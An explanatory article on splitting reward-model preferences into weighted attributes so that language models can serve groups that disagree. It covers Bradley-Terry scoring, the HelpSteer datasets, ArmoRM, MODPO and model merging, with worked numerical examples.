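# Splitting preferences into attributes to serve groups that disagree

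## Splitting a preference into attributes

Companies that build chatbots adjust their large language models after the initial training so that people like the answers better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores each answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

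Raters often disagree, partly because some are careless and partly because they want different things from an answer. Most systems still learn one score for everybody. One proposed remedy is to score each answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness, caution and brevity, and let each group decide how much each attribute counts.

### How comparisons become a score

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer y′ on prompt x depends only on the gap between the two scores:

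P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, the answer's score, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. For each recorded comparison, they compute a penalty, log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred answer is far ahead and grows steadily as it falls further behind. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Comparisons identify only differences in score, as a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't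 change any prediction.

Suppose that 60% of the recorded choices favour answer 1 over answer 2. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone picks answer 1 six times in ten or 60% of people always pick it and 40% never do, although in the second case two groups want opposite things.

Standard practice leans towards the first reading. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one truth. Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which discards even the 60-40 split. The next stage can also magnify a small reward gap. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and the developers weight the reward heavily (multiplying it by ten, say), a gap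 of 0.41 becomes odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of answer 1.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare pooled training to inventing a single user whose preferences match the population's average. They give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which fails 49% of people every time, or it can alternate in proportion, which fails everybody about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can do better than either. Their analysis also contains a point in favour of pooling: where people do agree, the single score is often the better choice, because a model that can distinguish between users may need more data to reach the same accuracy. (Pooled training also follows a particular voting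 rule, which matters later, when groups must share one set of weights.)

### One set of scores, several sets of weights

The remedy replaces the single score with a weighted sum. For group g, the score of answer y to prompt x is

r(g, x, y) = Σₖ w(g, k) · φ(k, x, y)

Here φ(k, x, y) is the answer's score on attribute k, which is the same for everyone, and w(g, k) is the weight that group g puts on that attribute. Barreto and colleagues use this form with separate weights for each person and with features that the model learns instead of named attributes. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, with the group's own score replacing the common one. The main attraction is that a newcomer's weights take little data to estimate. Once the attribute scores are fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the answers' scores, with only a handful of numbers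 to fit. Learning to score answers takes more work, but it is done only once for everyone.

Suppose someone asks how to fast safely for three days, and the answers are scored on two attributes, detail and caution. Answer 1 gives a full schedule with one brief warning and scores 0.9 on detail and 0.2 on caution. Answer 2 gives a rough outline with many warnings and scores 0.4 on detail and 0.8 on caution. Group A, 60% of the population, cares mostly about detail, while Group B, the other 40%, cares mostly about caution.

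| Whose weights | Detail | Caution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Population average | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.592 | 0.576 |

With the average weights, answer 1 scores higher by 0.016, so everybody gets it, even though group B prefers the other answer. Using separate weights gives both groups their first choice.

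Averaging the weights is itself a choice, and it can favour a different answer from a majority vote because it takes into account how strongly each group prefers its answer. If group A made up 55% of the population instead of 60%, a majority would still prefer answer 1, but the average weights would favour answer 2 because group B's preference is stronger (a margin of 0.38 against 0.28).

### What has to be true for this to work

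The example works because of four assumptions that it makes silently:

1. The attributes cover what people care about.
2. Groups agree on the scores and differ only in the weights.
3. Preferences add up across attributes.
4. One model can deliver what each set of weights asks for.

A set of attributes is incomplete when people care about something it doesn't score. Two answers on fasting might tie on detail and caution while one mentions Ramadan and the other treats fasting purely as a diet. Some readers will strongly prefer one answer, and no weights on detail and caution can express that preference. Adding attributes helps up to a point, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many learned features and too large a model, the system may in effect become a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing general that applies to new users.

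The assumption of shared scores is easy to miss because it is built into the notation, where φ has no label for the group. Suppose group B finds the warnings in answer 2 vague and would score that answer 0.3 on caution, not 0.8. Answer 2 is then worth 0.32 to group B and answer 1 is still worth 0.34, so the group prefers answer 1. A system that combined group B's exact weights with the shared scores would still give the group answer 2. A system that inferred the weights from group B's choices would make a different mistake. Because the group chose the answer with the lower shared caution score, the system would infer that members put more than half their weight on detail, when they wanted better caution.

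#### When preferences add up

A sum of separate values, one per attribute, can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy a condition called preferential independence. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if, whenever the options all share the same levels of the other attributes, the person's ranking of the options doesn't depend on what those levels are. With three or more attributes, and some technical assumptions such as continuity, a sum can represent the preferences exactly when every subset of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates this theorem and traces it to the economist Gerard Debreu and to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

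With two attributes, as in the fasting example, splitting a preference needs an extra condition on how trade-offs at different points match. Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* built on a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Here these would be the lines of equal detail, equal caution and equal total value. Total value can be written as the sum of a detail score and a caution score when the two axes can be rescaled so that the lines within each family are straight and parallel.

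Humour is a case where independence fails. Many people enjoy a joke in an answer about naming a goldfish and resent one in an answer about arranging a funeral. If the lightness of the topic is one attribute and humour is another, the goldfish answers need a positive weight on humour and the funeral answers need a negative one, so no single weight fits both. This goes unnoticed within one prompt, where the topic is fixed, but becomes a problem when weights that fit one conversation are applied to the next.

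*Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the measurement of preferences, gives the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The diner's choice of wine depends on the food, so separate scores for each can't simply be added. The paper reports that many authors blame such failures on badly structured attributes. For humour, the fix would be to replace "humour" with "humour that suits the topic". The scores could then be added again, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the new attribute takes more judgment to score, which gives groups more room to disagree about the scores themselves.

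Even where independence holds, adding scores can rank answers wrongly, depending on how people collected the scores. Suppose an answer's value is its correctness multiplied by its clarity, so that clarity adds little to an answer that is mostly wrong. An answer scoring 0.9 and 0.2 is then worth 0.18, and one scoring 0.5 on both is worth 0.25. Adding the raw scores with equal weights reverses the order, giving 1.1 and 1.0. Adding their logarithms instead would restore the correct order, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Smith and Dyer make the same argument with health and years of life. Rating each attribute on its own scale and adding the ratings requires a further condition, difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer find that practitioners routinely rely on this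 condition without mentioning it.

A weighted sum of fixed scores is also stricter than the theorem requires, because the theorem allows each attribute its own curve. The first warning in an answer, for example, may be worth more than the tenth. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two buyers of electric cars. Raising the range from 100 to 200 km is worth 2 units to a long-distance traveller, for whom 200 km is still poor, and 10 to a commuter, for whom it is already reasonably good. A single weight for range cannot capture this difference in where along the scale an improvement matters.

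Straight-line weights also can't represent some preferences for balance. If the fasting example had an answer 3 that scored 0.6 on detail and 0.5 on caution, neither of the other answers would beat it on both attributes. It would therefore lie on the trade-off curve, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But with any weights, one of the two lopsided answers would have a higher total, so someone who dislikes extremes would never see answer 3.

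Some people refuse to trade one attribute for another. If a person would accept no falsehood for any gain in warmth, no finite weight on truth can represent that preference. Many pluralist philosophers hold that values have no common measure, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, concede that steering by trade-offs is incompatible with that view.

Auriau and colleagues prove that when preferences add up across attributes, a finite series of questions can recover the separate value functions of two people, even if nobody records which answer came from whom. Each question asks for an exact exchange, such as what price would make a car with 400 km of range as good as a €30,000 car with 200 km. In their example, the two unlabelled replies are €34,000 and €43,000. The proof assumes that both people answer every question without error and that the points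 where their value functions bend are known in advance. Ordinary preference data contains much less information, because a rater only chooses between two texts and can make mistakes, so in practice such a system needs to know which choices came from the same person or group.

#### From scoring to writing

A reward model only scores answers. Getting a language model to write the answer that scores highest under a given set of weights is a separate problem. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable to a family of weightings if, for each weighting, the model scores at least as well on it when set to that weighting as it would under any other setting.

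This test is weak on its own because a model that ignores the setting has identical versions, which all tie and so pass. Their proposed benchmark is more demanding. It sets the model to each weighting in turn, scores it under that weighting, and adds up the scores. In the fasting example, a model that follows the weights scores 0.76 with group A and 0.72 with group B, for a total of 1.48, while a model that always gives answer 1 totals 1.10. In 2024 they knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models.

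### Three kinds of pluralism

Setting weights for each group is one way to serve people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

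*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to put access for people with limited mobility first would argue from that priority. A distributional model would endorse broad expansion half the time if half the population wanted it.

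Splitting a preference into attributes is a steerable method that uses a list of weights instead of a named perspective. For individual users, it differs greatly from matching population shares. In the fasting example, a model that randomly gave answer 1 to 60% of requests and answer 2 to the rest would satisfy people 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than the 60% it would satisfy by giving everyone answer 1. Matching shares makes more sense for other jobs, such as simulating a survey.

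Researchers disagree about whether tailoring answers to a single person counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it under steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user's taste correctly does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. Group weights call for the same caution, because a model may respond strongly to the label "group B" while following a stereotype of that group. Only the judgments of actual members can show whether it does.

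All of this assumes that the list of attributes has already been chosen. Sorensen and colleagues note that steerable pluralism requires somebody to decide which attributes a model may follow, and that the selection can be subjective or arbitrary. People's choices cannot determine the list, because different lists can fit the same choices equally well. In the example, we could replace detail and caution with thoroughness (detail plus caution) and boldness (detail minus caution). Group A's weights would become 0.5 on thoroughness and 0.3 on boldness, group B's would become 0.5 and −0.3, and every total would stay the same. With the first list, both groups value both attributes but to different degrees, while with the second, they agree completely about thoroughness and want opposite things on boldness. A designer who picks a list therefore also picks how to describe the groups' disagreement,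 and the four conditions don't specify who should make that choice.

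## HelpSteer and ArmoRM: human ratings on named attributes

In 2023 the chip company NVIDIA had people score chatbot answers on five attributes it had chosen. The resulting dataset, HelpSteer, can be used to check how independently named attributes vary. ArmoRM, a reward model from June 2024 trained partly on HelpSteer, combines attribute scores using weights that change from prompt to prompt.

### What the raters scored

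Ordinary comparison data doesn't record why one answer is better, so a model can learn a shortcut such as "longer is better". To avoid this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, recruited about 200 raters in the United States through Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Recruits took an English test and a training course, which ended with 35 practice ratings. The finished dataset has 37,120 answers, all from one NVIDIA language model that wrote four for each prompt. Raters judged each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, on five attributes:

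- **Helpfulness:** how useful the answer is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether the facts are right and the answer covers everything the prompt requires.
- **Coherence:** whether the answer is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- **Complexity:** how advanced the language is, from a child's level to an expert's.
- **Verbosity:** how long-winded the answer is.

Helpfulness is an overall rating of the answer. Correctness overlaps with it by definition, because an answer that leaves part of the task undone loses points on both. For complexity and verbosity, a 4 is better than a 0 only if the reader wants a more complex or longer answer.

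*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the attributes but collected the scores more carefully. About 1,000 raters, again all in the United States, scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, most of which came from conversations ChatGPT users had shared online. At least three raters scored each answer, compared with one in HelpSteer, and two more scored it if the first three differed by over 2 points on helpfulness.

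*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparisons. After scoring both answers, raters also said which one they preferred, how strongly and why. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the attribute scores and collected only comparisons with written reasons. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of answers, covering science, code and 13 languages besides English. Because NVIDIA stopped collecting attribute scores when it recruited this more varied group, the series can't show whether raters in different countries would give the same answer the same correctness score, as the assumption of shared scores requires.

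### How far the raters agreed

NVIDIA measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Agreement in HelpSteer2, first ratings | Agreement in HelpSteer2, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
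|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Agreement improved partly because the rules were clearer and partly because ratings were discarded. Wang and colleagues collected up to five scores per answer and kept the three closest together. Scale AI removed raters who often disagreed with the others, and the team dropped samples where helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset excludes about half of all ratings. Wang and colleagues concede that differences between raters can come from personal preference as well as from misunderstanding the task.

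The comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference went through a similar filter, which raised agreement (kappa) from 0.489 to 0.878. In one example from Wang and colleagues, four raters vote −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The procedure removes the −3 as an outlier, then discards the whole comparison because the remaining votes still span 4 points. HelpSteer3-Preference has the same rule, partly on the grounds that such a task may be "overly subjective". The rule makes sense for training a single score, but it deletes many of the most useful examples for a system meant to serve groups that disagree. Because the filter removes disagreement, the high final kappa is weak evidence that people agree.

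The rating instructions for HelpSteer2 also settled some questions of taste in advance. In one worked example, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3. Some people would prefer the full sentence, but a rater who follows the instructions gives it the lower score.

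### Five attributes, but fewer choices

In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%, so the combined figure is not a strong argument for splitting helpfulness into parts. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%.

A user who moves weight from helpfulness to correctness therefore changes very little. Suppose one group puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness, and another does the reverse. If the two attributes were unrelated, the groups would rank about one pair of answers in three differently. With the correlation in HelpSteer2, they would differ on about one pair in fifteen. (Both figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread.)

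Coherence also offers users little choice because its average score in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, so most answers are near the top. The remaining two attributes, complexity and verbosity, are nearly unrelated to helpfulness, but raters agreed on them less. The five attributes therefore give a user roughly one quality setting and at most two style settings.

These correlations come from a particular set of rated answers and could change with a different set. From the first dataset to the second, correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness and coherence a worse one. Wang and colleagues suggest that coherence probably predicts less because stronger models now write coherently almost all the time. Helpfulness and correctness would probably be less correlated in a dataset full of comforting falsehoods and unwelcome truths.

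Ratings cluster similarly in other datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness are closely related, while the attributes that participants said they cared about are only weakly related to the reasons they gave for their choices. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which covers 776 conversations with audio models, ratings of response quality and effectiveness correlate at 0.79. However, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that people's stated priorities remain linked to what they reward even after removing a "common perceived quality" that the attributes share.

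### How ArmoRM computes a score

NVIDIA initially combined its attributes with fixed weights, which were the same for every prompt and every user. For one HelpSteer2 reward model, the team searched for the weights that did best on a benchmark and got 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) comes from a university team with a different Wang from HelpSteer's. The team thought fixed weights were too rigid and wanted a reward model that people could inspect and adjust. If someone could see that 60% of an answer's score came from its length, for example, they could correct the model. The team's system, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), works in three steps, and a separate round of training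 sets the weights.

#### Attribute scores

ArmoRM starts from an existing ordinary reward model built on Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. This model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers. A new final layer multiplies those numbers by learned coefficients to predict 19 attribute scores. Regression sets the coefficients by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded ratings, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

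The 19 attributes come from several datasets. HelpSteer's human raters rated five, and GPT-4 rated another five for UltraFeedback. The team rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, for each answer, skipped any attribute that had no rating. Helpfulness appears twice, once from HelpSteer and once from UltraFeedback, because the team kept similar attributes separate when different judges had followed different rules. This avoids mixing standards, but it gives users fewer than 19 distinct choices.

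#### The correction for verbosity

Most of the scores rise with length. Since the next step allows no negative weights, it could not cancel this bias, so ArmoRM first subtracts some of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbosity

The team chose each λₖ so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers. Suppose λ is 0.4 for helpfulness. A wordy answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity gets an adjusted helpfulness score of 0.44. A brief answer that scores 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.58, so it now ranks higher.

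This correction imposes one taste on everyone. Taken literally, it even eliminates verbosity as an attribute, because removing the verbosity score's correlation with itself requires setting λ to 1, which reduces the score to zero. Someone who likes long answers then has no verbosity score to weight.

#### Weights from the prompt

A small neural network, the gating network, then computes the weights. It takes the prompt but not the answer as input, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted attribute scores. The weights depend on the prompt so that safety can count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and hardly at all when someone needs help with a maths problem.

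Weights that vary with the prompt partly solve the earlier problem with humour. If humour were one of the attributes, the network could give it weight when a user wants help naming a goldfish and none when a user is arranging a funeral. The network still could not lower a response's score for containing a joke, because that would require a negative weight.

#### Training the gating network

The gating network learns from pairwise comparisons in ten datasets while everything else in the model stays fixed. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one addition, a multiplier β on the gap between the two final scores, R₁ and R₂:

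P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(β · (R₁ − R₂))

Training adjusts β, which starts at 100, along with the gating network. Scores between 0 and 1 differ by small amounts, so multiplying by β is useful because it enlarges the gaps. With β at 100, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.

### From a top benchmark result to a supporting role

RewardBench, a 2024 test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Wang and colleagues reported 89.0 for ArmoRM, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. An NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2, with over 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. The published comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the gating network and how much from the extra data.

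Single-score models soon overtook ArmoRM. In October 2024, one from Wang and colleagues scored 94.1 on a version of RewardBench where ArmoRM scores 90.8. They also found that training on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, slightly better than the 92.4 from training on all five attributes. By May 2025 the best models exceeded 95, and Wang and colleagues judged RewardBench no longer relevant for comparing them. Their own best models either gave a single score or wrote a critique before scoring. The models that wrote critiques were more accurate but used over 100 times as much computing power per judgment.

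In 2026 ArmoRM is mainly a research subject. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), for example, tests it for social bias alongside four other reward models, none of which outputs separate attributes. Some research also uses attribute scores to supplement a single preference score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains both on top of the same underlying model. Researchers still use HelpSteer too, including in a 2026 study of training for trade-offs that the next section covers.

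Models that score attributes are therefore not the most accurate, at least on these tests. But the tests count only one choice per prompt as correct, so a model can't score higher by giving two groups different answers, and the results don't show whether attributes help people who disagree.

### Weights for prompts, not for people

The remedy described earlier has weights w(g, k) that depend on the group g. ArmoRM's formula has weights that depend on the prompt x instead:

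r(x, y) = Σₖ w(x, k) · r′ₖ(x, y)

No term in this formula represents a person. If a cautious reader and an impatient one both ask how to fast safely for three days, ArmoRM gives them the same weights and the same winning answer. Each training example also contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the gating network can only fit the pooled choices. ArmoRM therefore splits preferences into attributes but still serves an average user. The theory in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also leaves out who is judging, although its weights depend on both answers as well as the prompt.

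The simplest addition would be a multiplier for each group on each attribute. The gating network would still produce weights for the prompt, and the system would then multiply them by the group's multipliers and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the fasting example, the average weights are 0.56 on detail and 0.44 on caution, so the detailed answer scores slightly higher. If group B's multipliers are 1 for detail and 4 for caution, its weights become 0.24 and 0.76, and the cautious answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.37.

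Each group would need only 19 extra numbers, but learning them would require comparisons that record who made each choice, including the disagreements that NVIDIA's filters remove. The verbosity correction would also have to vary by group. Someone would have to check that the groups accept the attribute scores, since changing the weights can't fix a score that a group thinks is wrong.

Some later systems accept different weights. *UniARM* (2026) takes a list of weights as input, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five attributes to define a range of targets for a model to follow. But UniARM's training labels combine scores from existing reward models, and the targets in *Steerable Pluralism* are combinations of attribute ratings. Tests based on these labels and targets can show whether a system follows the weights it receives, but not whether any weights describe how real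 groups disagree.

### Do named attributes explain the score?

ArmoRM was also meant to let people see why it scores one answer above another. The obvious method, looking for the attribute with the largest weight, can give the wrong reason. Helpfulness can have the largest weight without being why an answer scores higher, as a made-up example with three attributes shows.

| Attribute | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Weight × difference |
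|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | +0.006 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.060 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Answer 2 scores 0.054 higher because of honesty, even though helpfulness has twice the weight. An attribute's weight affects the comparison only to the extent that the answers' scores on that attribute differ.

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) made this objection to a related kind of reward model, a mixture of experts. Their model has 20 unnamed scoring units, or experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. Earlier work described each expert by the prompts where it received the most weight, which shows which topics an expert handles but not which qualities in an answer it scores highly. The new method picks the pairs of answers where the weight multiplied by the difference in the expert's scores is largest,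 and asks a language model to describe what those pairs have in common.

The team compared the two methods on the same model, using comparisons from Reddit. The expert and the full model preferred the same answer in 77.9% of the examples picked by weight and 93.4% of those picked by the new method. Five human raters found the new method's examples more coherent and its descriptions better than those from three existing systems. However, deleting the expert changed the model's choice in only about 8% of the examples under either method.

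ArmoRM has an advantage here because its developers know which ratings each score is meant to predict. Its users can also apply the same fix by reading the last column of the table instead of the weights. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. When Wang and colleagues trained their model without the terms that push experts to differ, all 20 experts learned almost the same rule, and deleting one changed just 0.02% of choices. Similarly, if ArmoRM's two helpfulness scores usually agree, weight can move from one to the other with hardly any effect on the result, so neither weight means much on its own.

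Even correct arithmetic doesn't show how the model arrived at the attribute scores. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how much each internal component appeared to add to ArmoRM's score, then swapped that component's activity between the better and the worse answer to measure how much the score changed. The two resulting rankings of components were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027. Because the gating network changes the weights with each prompt, Nadaf used an average of the 19 attributes, so the result doesn't show that any particular attribute has the wrong name. It does mean that a breakdown such as "mostly honesty" describes the last step of the calculation, and that finding out what the model scores as honesty takes separate experiments.

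## MODPO and merging: one model per trade-off

The most direct way to fit a language model to a group's attribute weights is to train a separate model for every set of weights somebody might want. A method called MODPO reduces the compute needed for each training run, while merging models reduces the number of runs.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

MODPO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the reward of a model's answers but subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point, the reference model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with ArmoRM's β.) For any reward r, the ideal result has a simple form:

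π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier example used this formula, with β at 0.1, to convert a reward gap of 0.41 into odds of 58 to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

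r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Apart from the last term, an answer's reward is now a measure of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference model did. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A language model can therefore double as a reward model, and developers can fit it to the comparisons directly. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

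P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β · d), where d = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Before training, d is 0 and the predicted chance is 50%. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, d rises to 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the predicted chance rises to 61%. Each training step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

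### Adding a second attribute

DPO on its own still learns one pooled preference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to a weighted sum. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), needs comparisons for one attribute, such as helpfulness, and a reward model for the other, such as harmlessness. It replaces β · d in the DPO formula with

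z = (1/w) · (β · d − (1 − w) · m)

- **w** is the weight on helpfulness, above 0 and at most 1. Harmlessness gets the rest, 1 − w.
- **d** is the same quantity as in DPO, where y⁺ is now the more helpful answer.
- **β** is again the strength of the pull towards the reference model.
- **m**, the margin, is the harmlessness score of the more helpful answer minus that of the less helpful one.

The formula follows from DPO. If the model maximises the weighted sum, β · d equals the gap in that sum, which is w times the helpfulness gap plus (1 − w) · m. Solving for the helpfulness gap gives z. The chance that raters find y⁺ more helpful is then σ(z), and developers train the model to predict those judgments.

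Suppose 73% of raters find answer 1 more helpful than answer 2, a helpfulness gap of 1, but answer 1 scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. With w at 0.5, the best value of β · d is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so training makes the more helpful answer less likely. With w at 0.8 it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and training makes that answer more likely. The comparisons are the same in both cases. (A weight of 0.5 means equal importance only if the two attributes have comparable scales.)

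MODPO in theory has the same best solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and it took less compute in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Each model needed 4.0 GPU-hours instead of 13.8 on a task balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on long-form question answering. In a controlled test, where the same two existing reward models supplied the preferences and graded the results, MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. Other tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or trained reward models as judges, but none used people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine as a weighted sum.

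MODPO fixes the attribute weights during training, so each trade-off needs its own model, unlike with models that take the weights as input when someone uses them. Two attributes in steps of 0.1 require 11 models, which is manageable, especially since each can be stored as an adapter, a small set of changes to a shared base model. HelpSteer's five attributes would require 1,001 models at the same steps.

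### Averaging models instead of training more

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training just one model per attribute and averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a user who gives completeness a weight of 0.3 and factuality a weight of 0.7, each parameter of the merged model is 0.3 times its value in the completeness model plus 0.7 times its value in the factuality model. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. With five attributes, this method needs five training runs, no matter how many weightings people request.

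It is surprising that this works, because a neural network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters. Averaging networks trained separately from scratch generally fails. But models that start from the same pretrained network and don't move far from it often have a property called linear mode connectivity. In the version Rame and colleagues use, the merged model scores at least the average of the originals' scores on every attribute. If one model scores 0.8 on completeness and 0.4 on factuality, and the other the reverse, an equal mix should score at least 0.6 on both.

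Rame and colleagues tested merging on summarising news and Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on image captioning, image generation and simulated walking. Merging generally gave a trade-off curve close to that of training a separate model for each weighting. Measured by distance from an ideal outcome, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit, while separate training scored 0.340 and 1.186. Theory doesn't fully guarantee this result. They argue that some mix is best for each user, but their argument covers only users whose preferences are weighted sums.

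*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied merging to preferences that contradict each other. Six models were trained in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight possible combinations, and the system averages the three matching models. The paper mainly compared this method with a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt.

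Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models to this rival in 53% of comparisons, but human raters preferred them in only 44%. Both judged answers to 50 prompts against assigned preferences, so neither result shows whether merging satisfies people who hold those preferences. Merging did make it easier to add new styles. Jang and colleagues trained two more models to add sassy and sarcastic styles, while the rival had to be trained on 16 combinations from the start. With these styles included, GPT-4 preferred the merged models 59% of the time.

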